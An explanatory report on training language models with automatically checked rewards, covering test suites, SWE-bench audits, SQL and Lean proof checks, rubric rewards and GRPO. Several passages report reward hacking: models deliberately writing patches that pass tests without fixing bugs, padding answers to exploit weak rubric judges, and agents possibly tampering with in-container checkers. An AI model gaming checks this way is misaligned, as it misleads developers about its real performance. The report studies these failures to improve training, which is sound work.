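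Even the hidden tests cover only four inputs, and many public test suites cover about as few. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, averages 3.1 tests per problem, and an extended version, MBPP+, averages 105.4. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on the same 250 problems, once with the original tests as the reward and once with only the extra tests. In the main experiment, the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two versions differed by only 0.20 points on new problems.

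Zhang then reviewed the 2,821 cases in which a program was rewarded for passing the original tests but failed the extra ones. Only about 48% of these programs were definitely wrong, so the larger suite's results also contain errors. Zhang limits the conclusions to short training runs on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

### Tests for changes to a whole repository

Most professional programming means changing existing code. SWE-bench, a benchmark whose format many training sets share, uses real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The model gets a report and the code from before the fix, and submits a patch, a set of changes to the code.

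OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes two groups of tests, and a patch must pass every test in both to count. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code and must keep passing. If a patch repaired fib but broke another function in the same file, it would pass the fail-to-pass tests, but a pass-to-pass test could catch the damage.

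Each task needs a container holding a working copy of the project and the right versions of all the software the project depends on. The task also needs a reference patch, normally the one the project's developers wrote. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes an automated procedure that runs all of the project's tests before and after the reference patch and keeps the task only if at least one test changes from failing to passing. The procedure repeats this three times and drops tasks whose results vary. For *Longtail-SWE* (2026), which covers less common programming languages, an AI agent also compares the tests with the problem description and rewrites tests that only one particular solution could pass.

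#### Correct patches that fail

Tests written for one patch often reject other correct patches. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Of those tasks, 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

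The tests for 35.5% of the reviewed tasks required details that a correct solution need not have. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a patch that uses any other name fails. The tests for another 18.8% checked for features outside the description. One of these tasks describes a single bug, but its tests check all three bugs that the original patch fixed.

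The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked because a strong model kept failing them. Even so, the roughly 82 flawed tasks it found make up 16% of all 500.

#### Wrong patches that pass

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked an older and a newer language model to write patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would pass the tests without solving the problem. The older model succeeded on 22.4% of tasks and the newer one on 57.8%, if a patch counts whenever it behaves differently from the reference patch on some input. But a patch that behaves differently can still be a valid fix. The figures fall to 8.2% and 21.8% if only differences on inputs described in the bug report count.

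Those patches came from a model that was trying to fool the tests. Rajan also examined 873 patches from a public training set containing only attempts that passed. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case described in the bug report, and a language model that reviewed the differences judged 6.9% of the patches to be wrong. In a newer set from NVIDIA, the figure was 2.3%. These percentages are probably closer than the results of deliberate attacks to the share of wrong patches that an ordinary training run would reward.

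Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a much higher estimate in *TestJack*. They took 4,487 attempts that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For each one, a language model looked for requirements the attempt might violate and wrote tests for them. The researchers kept a test only if the reference solution passed it and a second model confirmed that the task description required the behaviour it tested. By this standard, 34.4% of the passing attempts were wrong.

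Both projects checked passing attempts on the DeepSWE benchmark, though from different models. Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of the attempts they checked, while Rajan confirmed only 12 of 1,344 (0.9%) as wrong and calls that figure a lower bound. However, 542 of Rajan's 1,344 patches (40%) differed from the reference on a stated requirement before the review narrowed them down. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from how readily each project treats a difference as a mistake.

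Better tests take skilled labour. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in another popular benchmark. As part of this work, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the 200 tasks that audits had flagged, or about two hours per task. In 141 of the 480 tasks, the tests required something the instructions never stated. In 34, the tests were too weak, and one accepted a cache (a store of recent results) that never saved or returned anything. After the repairs, Rajan still found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

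### Countable instructions

A short function can check instructions such as "stay under 100 words", "write exactly four bullet points" or "never use a comma" by counting or searching the text. The check needs no stored answer, so a developer can add such a constraint to almost any prompt.

The function still needs exact definitions. A program that splits text at spaces counts "well-known" as one word, and a program that also splits at hyphens counts it as two, so the same answer can pass one and fail the other. A larger problem is that the check doesn't measure content, so an empty answer passes a limit of under 100 words. Developers who train on these constraints need a separate reward for writing quality.

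### Database queries

In a typical task using SQL, a language for searching databases, the model gets a question in English and has to write a query that answers it. The check runs the model's query and a reference query on the same database and compares the results. The check needs a database with realistic contents and a reference query for each question.

A wrong query can return the correct result by luck. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) describes a query that averages the prices of individual items when it should average the totals of whole orders. If a customer has placed two single-item orders, at $20 and $40, both the wrong query and the correct one return $30. If the customer then orders two more items together, at $10 and $50, the correct average rises to $40, but the wrong query still returns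 $30.

Zhu and Choi measured how often this happens using a program that tests whether two queries return the same results on every database up to a certain size. Over 300 training steps, 32.8% of the rewards went to queries that were not equivalent to the reference, and the share did not fall as the model improved.

One remedy is to use more databases. Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, also ran each query on several hidden copies of the database with altered contents. The share of faulty queries that earned full reward fell from 29.5% to 16.8%, and the stricter check rejected none of 2,847 correct queries. (These percentages aren't directly comparable with Zhu and Choi's 32.8%, which is a share of the rewards.) Training a small model on a version of this check did not improve its accuracy on the same kind of question, perhaps because the old and new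 rewards disagreed on only 5% to 7% of rollouts.

According to *DualSQL* (2026), a common method of comparing results accepts some wrong ones because it ignores duplicate rows and row order, and it rejects correct results whose columns are in a different order.

Comparing results also gives no credit for a nearly correct query. *Reward Blindness* (2026) gives the example of a query that is correct except that it searches for "Female" where the database has "F". It earns 0, the same as a nonsensical query. Some developers therefore use graded rewards, as they do for code. *TRUST-SQL* (2026) gives 1.0 for a correct result, 0.2 for a query that runs but returns the wrong result, and 0 for one that does not run.

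Mistakes in the reference queries may do more harm than any of this. Zhu and Choi had experts examine about 2,500 questions from a widely used training set and found at least one error in 61% of them. Training on the corrected questions raised a model's accuracy on one benchmark by 7.2 points, while training on the original set, nearly four times as large, lowered it by 7.0 points. Matching a final answer carries the same risk, because if the stored answer is wrong, the check rejects every correct solution.

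### Formal proofs

A correct final answer is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it is correct, but a program can check a whole proof if the model writes it in a formal language. Lean is the most common one in this research. The developer supplies a theorem in Lean, the model writes a proof, and a small core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The reward is 1 if the kernel accepts the proof. The model can use any valid argument, and nobody needs to know a proof in advance.

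This is the strongest guarantee any of these checks gives, but it covers only the theorem as written in Lean. Somebody has to translate the original problem, and the translation can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Lean gives every arithmetic operation a result, even where ordinary mathematics leaves it undefined. Dividing 2 by 0 gives 0, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 when the numbers are natural numbers. A statement such as

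$$n - 1 + 1 = n \quad \text{for every natural number } n$$

looks obviously true, but in Lean it is false for $n = 0$, because $0 - 1$ is 0 and adding 1 gives 1. No proof exists, so every rollout on that task earns 0.

The opposite error makes a theorem trivial. If a theorem begins "for every number that is below 3 and above 5", Lean accepts a proof of any conclusion, because no such number exists. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports an automated search of public Lean benchmarks for problems like these. The search raised 4,833 warnings, and the researchers could prove that 399 of them were real defects.

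One way to catch contradictory assumptions is to replace the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and run the proof again. If Lean still accepts it, the proof never depended on the conclusion. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes this test, which was prompted by a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals (functions used in optics). Its translation back into ordinary mathematics had looked faithful, but two of the theorem's assumptions contradicted each other.

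The developer must also confirm that the model proved the theorem it was given. *ProofVMM* (2026) describes a contribution to a Lean project in which the kernel had accepted 21 supporting theorems but the main theorem was still unproved.

Translation takes skill, so researchers have tried to automate it. Gupta and Joshi mention a system that translates a model's ordinary answers into Lean and then tries to prove them. About 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, which is worse than the rule-based answer checkers in Huang and colleagues' study.

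### The end state of a simulated application

An agent that books a flight or reorganises files may not produce any answer to compare. The developer can instead let it work in a copy of the application and then check the final state of that copy. *FrogNano* (2026) notes that two benchmarks it uses check different things. SWE-bench tests a patch, while Terminal-Bench, which sets command-line tasks, tests the final state of the container.

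An agent might be asked to cancel a customer's order for a kettle in a copy of an online shop. The check looks up the order in the shop's database and gives a reward of 1 if its status is "cancelled", whatever sequence of clicks the agent used. An agent that cancels all the customer's orders earns the same reward unless the check also confirms that the other orders are unchanged. This second condition serves the same purpose as a pass-to-pass test, but the developer has to work out what might go wrong, because an application seldom comes with a ready-made list of possible failures.

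The developer has to build the application, fill it with data, reset it before each rollout and write the conditions. If the checking program runs in the container the agent used, the agent may be able to tamper with the program.

The published audits find fairly few errors in the better-made checks of this type. Rajan recreated 142 passing attempts from Terminal-Bench 2 and judged four of them wrong. In one, the agent wrote a program to draw random samples. The program gave wrong results for skewed distributions but passed because the check tested it only on the standard normal distribution.

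Rajan also took the reference outputs for 40 scientific tasks, corrupted them in known ways and ran the checks again. Thirty-five of the checks accepted nothing clearly wrong. One of the other five tested only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it accepted a table with some of its results missing. As of September 2026, Gupta and Joshi had found audits of checks on agents but no studies of how errors in these checks affect training.

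### The checks compared

The costs in this table are rough rankings. The cost to write is the cost of one more task, once the checking software exists.

| Kind of check | Cost to run | Cost to write | Typical error | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Very low, or moderate if a model compares the answers | Low: a question and its answer | Rejects a correct answer in an unusual form | Mathematics, science questions |
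| Compilation and types | Very low | Almost nothing | Accepts a program that does the wrong thing | Code |
| Unit tests for a function | Low | Moderate: enough varied inputs | Accepts a program that fails on untested inputs | Short programs |
| Tests for a repository | High | High: a container, a reference patch and a review of the tests | Rejects a valid fix, or accepts an incomplete one | Software engineering |
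| Countable instructions | Very low | Very low | Accepts bad writing that meets the limit | Format and length |
| Query results | Low | Moderate: a database and a correct reference query | Accepts a wrong query that matches by luck | Data analysis |
| Formal proof | Moderate | High: a faithful formal statement | Accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement | Mathematics |
| End state | High | High: a working application and a list of conditions | Misses side effects | Agents that use software |

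## Tasks no program can score, and what is used for them

None of these checks measures whether a letter of condolence is kind or a research plan is sensible. Before moving a task to automatic checks, a developer has to determine whether a program can test for some condition, whether meeting that condition amounts to doing the job well, and whether the model can attempt the task many times in parallel from the same starting point.

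| Task | Condition a program can test | Does meeting it mean a job well done? | Can the model repeat it at scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the primes below 20 | The answer is 77 | Yes | Yes |
| Fix a bug in a repository | The tests pass | Mostly, but the code may be clumsy | Yes |
| Cancel an order in an online shop | The order's status is "cancelled" | Only if nothing else has changed | Only in a copy of the shop |
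| Summarise a report in 100 words | The word count | No | Yes |
| Make a new company profitable | The accounts show a profit | Largely | No |
| Write a letter of condolence | None | Not applicable | Yes |

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a "law" that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He gives a longer list of what makes a task suitable for training: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes only seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked as well as passed or failed.

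Wei notes that preparation can make a task easier to check. Marking a competition problem is trivial with an answer key, and with a thorough set of tests, nobody has to read through the code. Preparation doesn't help much with some tasks. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and finding out whether a new diet is healthy would take years.

Even code can be hard to score fully with a program. Barber and Denain, writing for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build training environments. One researcher told them that many solutions may pass the unit tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs. A developer can still use the tests for such a task, but has to reward good design in some other way.

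### Grindability and computer use

Wei's list is about checking a finished attempt. The third question is also about the attempt itself, and concerns a property that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls "grindability" in his June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. A task is grindable if a developer can run many rollouts in parallel in a simulator that behaves the same way every time.

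Patel uses the idea to explain why models had improved more slowly at computer use (operating ordinary websites and applications) than at code and mathematics. It is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from Etsy, so a lack of checks can't be the reason. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a code repository, but they can't all practise the same checkout on Amazon's live site, because Amazon would detect and block them. Barber and Denain report that Amazon has blocked most AI agents and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool.

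Developers can build copies of websites instead. Patel says this takes a lot of labour, and a lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many of the copies are too buggy to be useful. Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once models can build accurate copies themselves. He also mentions other causes of the slow progress, such as a shortage of good visual data in pretraining, but he cannot measure how much each one matters.

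Developers have begun to automate some of this labour. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a system that generates computer-use tasks along with their checks. Each task has a starting state $\mathcal{E}_0$ and a completed state $\mathcal{E}^*$, and its check $R$ must satisfy

$$R(\mathcal{E}_0) = 0, \qquad R(\mathcal{E}^*) = 1$$

This rules out checks that reward an agent for doing nothing or reject the reference solution, but not the flawed check on the kettle order, which ignores whether the agent also cancelled the customer's other orders. A second stage therefore tries to break the checks and repairs those that fail.

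Some jobs can't be reproduced for training at all. Patel's examples include building a business, winning court cases and helping a candidate win an election. The agent has to act in the real world, and the result may take months or years. Nobody can rerun an election a thousand times with small changes to see which decision mattered. Patel argues that models need this repetition because they learn so little from each attempt.

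### What takes the place of a check

People can often recognise good work afterwards but can't write a complete scoring rule beforehand, as Will Brown of Prime Intellect described in a talk for AI Engineer (2026). Human preference labels were designed for this case, and developers still use them. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists preference training as one of three main methods, alongside supervised fine-tuning and RLVR.

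Developers can also train a reward model on comparisons made by an AI, as in RLAIF, which Liu and colleagues say can match human feedback on summarising and dialogue at much lower cost. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a reward model that instead learns to recognise expert writing. It is meant to counter the fluent but poor text that models tend to produce when they train on writing tasks without a reliable reward.

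A third option is to skip the separate reward model and have an LLM judge score each answer during training. Lambert says that modern training environments rely heavily on such judges where no program can score the answers. DeepSeek used preference-based reward models for part of R1's training but stopped using them in its next generation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says that the company wrote rubrics for tasks that are hard to check and trained the language model to judge answers as well as write them. It says this approach needed only a small set of human annotations.

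Users provide a fourth signal. The code editor Cursor, for example, trains its suggestion model on which edits people accept. Such data is plentiful and reflects real work, but an accepted edit may still contain a mistake the user missed. Patel says existing systems like this learn one narrow thing from millions of users, because a single user's sessions provide too little training data.

### How rubric rewards work

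A rubric splits quality into separate criteria, and an LLM judge decides whether an answer meets each one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the decisions as follows:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 if not. A negative weight marks something the answer should avoid. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has a weight of 5 for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about other symptoms, and −2 for stating a firm diagnosis. An answer that advises emergency care, doesn't ask about other symptoms and avoids a firm diagnosis scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

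The result resembles partial credit on unit tests, except that each $g_k$ is a language model's judgment rather than the outcome of a test. The criteria still help because judging whether an answer advises emergency care is easier than judging whether the answer is good.

### An experiment with research plans

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans. Carrying out every plan to see whether it worked would have been too slow and expensive, so they used rubrics drawn from published papers. For each paper, one language model wrote up to three research goals, each with a reference plan and a rubric of 15 criteria for a good plan. A second model cut each rubric to ten criteria and kept the best goal from each paper. This gave 6,872 training goals in machine learning.

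The model in training, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, received only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model acted as judge and also received the rubric and the reference plan, which made judging easier than planning. The judge counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan followed all seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan ran over 750 words or ignored the required format. Early runs without a length limit produced much longer plans, since a longer plan has more chances to meet a criterion.

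Twenty-five machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals, with three experts for each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original's. They also judged 84% of the rubric criteria to be necessary for a good plan. But they more often found the original model's plans clearer to carry out and more feasible.

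The judge did not detect this problem. During training, it rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, rated them as decreasingly efficient. After about 120 training steps, the judge's overall scores kept rising but Claude's did not, so the researchers used the checkpoint from step 100.

In a smaller experiment, Goel and colleagues compared rubric rewards with supervised fine-tuning on the reference plans. The original four-billion-parameter model met 12.0% of the criteria, as judged by Claude. Fine-tuning lowered this to 3.4%, because the model copied the style of the reference plans but began to ignore explicit requirements. Reinforcement learning with rubric rewards raised it to 29.7%.

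The team could get rewards for new plans without waiting for experts, and ran the human study only once, at the end, because of its cost. This saved a lot of time. But they used a stronger model to decide when to stop, and they point out that a lab training a frontier model has no stronger model and would need human experts for that step too.

### When the judge or the rubric is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how rubric rewards fail on medical and scientific questions. They trained the same model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they had a panel of three frontier models check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met, and counted those that all three rejected.

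With the weak judge, the panel rejected 39% of the new credits in medicine at the start and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges wrongly gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, implied something it should have stated, or covered roughly the right topic. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

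Even when the model had trained with the stronger judge, frontier models rated its answers higher than the original model's with the rubrics, but lower when judging overall quality without one. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

This seems to conflict with Goel and colleagues' finding that experts preferred the trained model. The rubrics may explain part of the difference. All the criteria in the Scale AI datasets had positive weights, so a model could raise its score by adding material and lost no points for adding too much. Goel and colleagues limited output length, applied general guidelines to every criterion and stopped training early. They also had people make the final judgment, while Mahmoud and colleagues used language models. Neither experiment shows which of these differences mattered most.

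### Complement or replacement?

Liu and colleagues see RLVR as a complement to RLHF. They argue that automatic checks usually measure quality narrowly and leave out helpfulness, safety, tone and style, so developers will still need human feedback for subjective tasks.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Where and What to Reward*. They trained copies of a four-billion-parameter base model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the type of reward. The "web" prompts were questions with known answers, mostly from science and engineering, and the "chat" prompts were open-ended requests. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's open-ended answers to those of a reference model.

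| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no further training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web, check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
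| Half mathematics with check, half chat with reward model | 81.0 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |

Training on mathematics with answers checked by a program improved open-ended answers a great deal, but the gain on AlpacaEval 2 was less than half that from training on chat with a reward model. More checkable data did not make up the difference, as another model trained on 46 times as many questions, drawn from the web and also checked, scored only 30.3 on the benchmark. Part of the gain may also have little to do with mathematics, since a base model has not yet learned to answer requests properly and almost any training of this kind could teach it to.

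Surprisingly, training on chat with the reward model, without reference answers, raised the mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics with a check. The gap was clearer on the hardest problems. On recent AIME exams, the model trained with the check scored 14.3, against 11.7 for the one trained on chat. Each run took about three hours, so these results provide little evidence about DeepSeek's worry that models exploit reward models in long runs.

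Other researchers have found that the two kinds of reward work well together. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a project in which combining checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict how software will respond to an agent's actions. An LLM judge scores the predictions, and a program also checks some of them, which makes it harder for the model to exploit the judge.

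The opposing view is that most valuable work can be turned into checkable tasks, or that models will get better at it anyway as they train on such tasks. In a 2026 interview with Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said models already generalise well beyond the tasks they train on. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, broadly agrees but says models do less well on unfamiliar tasks. It adds that more work is checkable than it seems, because parts of larger tasks can be checked. For example, a program can confirm that the figures in a presentation match the spreadsheet, even though it can't judge whether the presentation is persuasive.

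Commercial demand fits this view. Barber and Denain found that AI labs still wanted many coding tasks, but that demand was also growing fast for office tasks ("enterprise workflows") such as filing expense reports, building pivot tables and updating customer records. One founder expected this business to "explode", but also said that labs choose work that is both valuable and quantifiable. The growth therefore shows that a lot of office work can be checked, but not that most valuable work can be.

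Researchers have also tried to build checks for creative tasks. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) turns writing or summarising into a game in which one player is secretly a spy. Players earn more for their writing if fewer others suspect them, and they are also rewarded for identifying the spy. A program can calculate both rewards without a human or an LLM judge. However, the rewards measure success at the game, so the method depends on good writing being the way to win.

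There is limited evidence on how well skills learned through reinforcement learning transfer to other tasks. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, says in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that reinforcement learning already generalises in practice. Patel is more doubtful. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he notes that an industry builds environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He thinks a system that learned as people do would not need such training. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks transfer less well than others.

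Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a check. Barber and Denain include an LLM judge with a rubric among the graders used in these environments. If that counts, a developer can turn nearly any written work into a checkable task, though with the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found. If only a program counts, the results from Yin and colleagues support the first view, because open-ended answers improved most with a learned reward. That reward doesn't require fresh human labels, though. DeepSeek reduced human annotation for tasks that RLVR can't be used for, so human labelling can shrink even if RLVR is never extended to them.

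Aggarwal and colleagues link the two approaches by first training a language model to judge answers, rewarding it for correct judgements on tasks with known answers. They then use this judge to compare another model's answers, including answers to open-ended instructions that no program can check. In their tests, this worked better than an ordinary reward model or rule-based checks.

### From labelling answers to writing tasks

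People still do much of the work, but at a different point in the process. Mercor, Surge and other companies that used to sell mainly human-labelled data now sell training environments too. Barber and Denain were told that subject expertise and prompting skill matter more for creating tasks than a background in machine learning. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, describes a legal environment that the company built with lawyers from leading firms.

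Preference labels go out of date as the model changes, but a task or a rubric can score any number of answers from later versions, so the same hour of an expert's work can be used to judge more answers. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) applies this to searching financial documents. Only specialists can judge whether a search query is good, and they don't have time to rate every attempt, so the method turns a small, fixed amount of their judgement into a reusable reward. Rubrics can still go out of date, and Mahmoud and colleagues cite research showing that one written before training can miss faults that appear only as the model changes.

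One founder said that managing experts and controlling quality is harder than finding them, and a researcher worried about contractors secretly using language models to do the work. Several people called management and quality control the main obstacle to producing more tasks, which suggests that a developer may still have to wait for people before it can train.

Reference answers can also be expensive. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested whether a model could learn without them by treating its own most common answer to each question as correct. Performance improved at first and then collapsed. Rewarding wrong answers made the model's most common answers less accurate, which made the next round of rewards worse. When the researchers removed the questions on which the most common answer was wrong, training stayed stable.

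In practice a developer doesn't know which answers are wrong, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers. One estimated whether the most common answer to a question was reliable, and the other picked the unreliable questions where a correct answer would change the training signal most. With reference answers for only 20% of the questions, they came much closer to the results of training with reference answers for all of them. They tested this on mathematics and logic problems, for which reference answers are relatively easy to find.

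## Training a model on pass and fail results

Most open reasoning models are trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which turns passes and fails into changes in a model's weights. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning and later used it to train R1.

### GRPO step by step

A pass is more worth reinforcing on a task that the model usually fails than on one it nearly always solves, so the training algorithm needs an estimate of the expected reward. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets this from a value network, which predicts the final reward from a partly written answer. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoided the value network by using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the Nature version of DeepSeek's R1 paper. Their supplement explains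 that the value network is usually about as large as the model being trained. Its predictions are also poor for long reasoning, because the model may later revise what it has written.

GRPO estimates the expected reward from other attempts at the same task:

1. The model generates a group of $G$ rollouts for one prompt.
2. The check gives each rollout a reward $r_i$, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
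3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, $\bar r$, from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, $s$. The result is the rollout's advantage, $A_i$.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Suppose the model makes eight rollouts and two pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. A pass has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and a fail has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

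| Rollout | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Each pass counts three times as much as each fail, but there are three times as many fails, so the advantages add up to zero. If only one rollout had passed, its advantage would have been 2.65. If seven had passed, each pass would have had an advantage of 0.38, and the one fail −2.65.

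Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a passing answer contains an unnecessary step, training makes that step more probable too. Training favors useful steps over unnecessary ones only across many rollouts, because the useful steps appear more often in passes than in fails.

The full objective limits how far each batch of rollouts can move the model:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}$$

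$q$ is the prompt, $o_i$ a rollout, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the version of the model that generated it. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and made 16 updates from them, so by the later updates the model had moved away from $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The ratio $\rho_i$ measures how much more or less probable the rollout has become. Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio further once it has passed the margin $\epsilon$ in the desired direction. The last term is the usual KL penalty.

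GRPO's main benefit seems to be that it needs fewer computing resources than PPO. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with common default settings but nearly matched it after careful tuning.

### Choosing tasks by pass rate

If all eight rollouts pass, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all eight fail. In both cases, the model learns nothing about the task from the group, although the developer has spent compute on eight rollouts.

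For a task with pass rate $p$, the chance that a group contains at least one pass and one fail is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 25% | 90% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 70% | 94% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 99% | 8% | 15% | 47% |

Developers therefore look for tasks with a minimum pass rate. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At a 2% pass rate, about a quarter of groups of 16 rollouts are useful. At 0.1%, nearly all the rollouts are wasted. A task that the model never passes might also be impossible, so one founder wanted evidence that a person had solved it without seeing the answer.

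One interviewee suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. A plausible reason is that the model can gain at most another 30 points, and the same rollouts could go to a task with more room for improvement. The formula doesn't explain the threshold, because at 70% almost every group still contains both passes and fails.

Researchers have also changed the algorithm to deal with uninformative groups. Gupta and Joshi describe DAPO, a variant that discards groups in which every rollout has the same reward. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, reduces the weight of rare passes and fails by not dividing by the standard deviation. Neither helps if the model never succeeds. For that case, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends supervised fine-tuning first, then partial credit if the reward is still zero.

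Pass rates change during training, so developers want tasks of varied difficulty. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described a mix with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. As the model improves on the easier tasks, some of the tasks it used to fail every time become learnable.

Each task eventually becomes too easy to teach the model anything, but developers can reuse it many times first. Lambert says supervised fine-tuning usually goes through its data once or twice, while RLVR can go through a small set of problems hundreds or thousands of times. Once a task is too easy, developers can still use its check to test later versions, but they need harder tasks to keep training. Replacing preference labels with checks therefore doesn't end the need for new data with each revision.

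### Small gains in Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues used PPO for Tülu 3. The mathematics half of their tasks came from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and MATH, a collection of competition problems. The other half were instructions with constraints. The team started from models that had already been through DPO and measured the change:

| Benchmark | 8B model | 70B model | 405B model |
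|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 → 43.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 59.9 → 67.3 |
| IFEval (constraints) | 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 85.0 → 86.0 |
| Average of all benchmarks | 64.4 → 64.8 | 75.9 → 76.0 | 79.6 → 80.7 |

(The team tested the 405-billion-parameter model on a slightly different set of benchmarks, so its average isn't comparable with the others.)

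Most of the gains were small, and they came on the skills the team had trained. The training problems also came from the same two collections as the mathematics tests. The 70B model gained nothing on GSM8K, probably because it already solved almost all the problems in that test.

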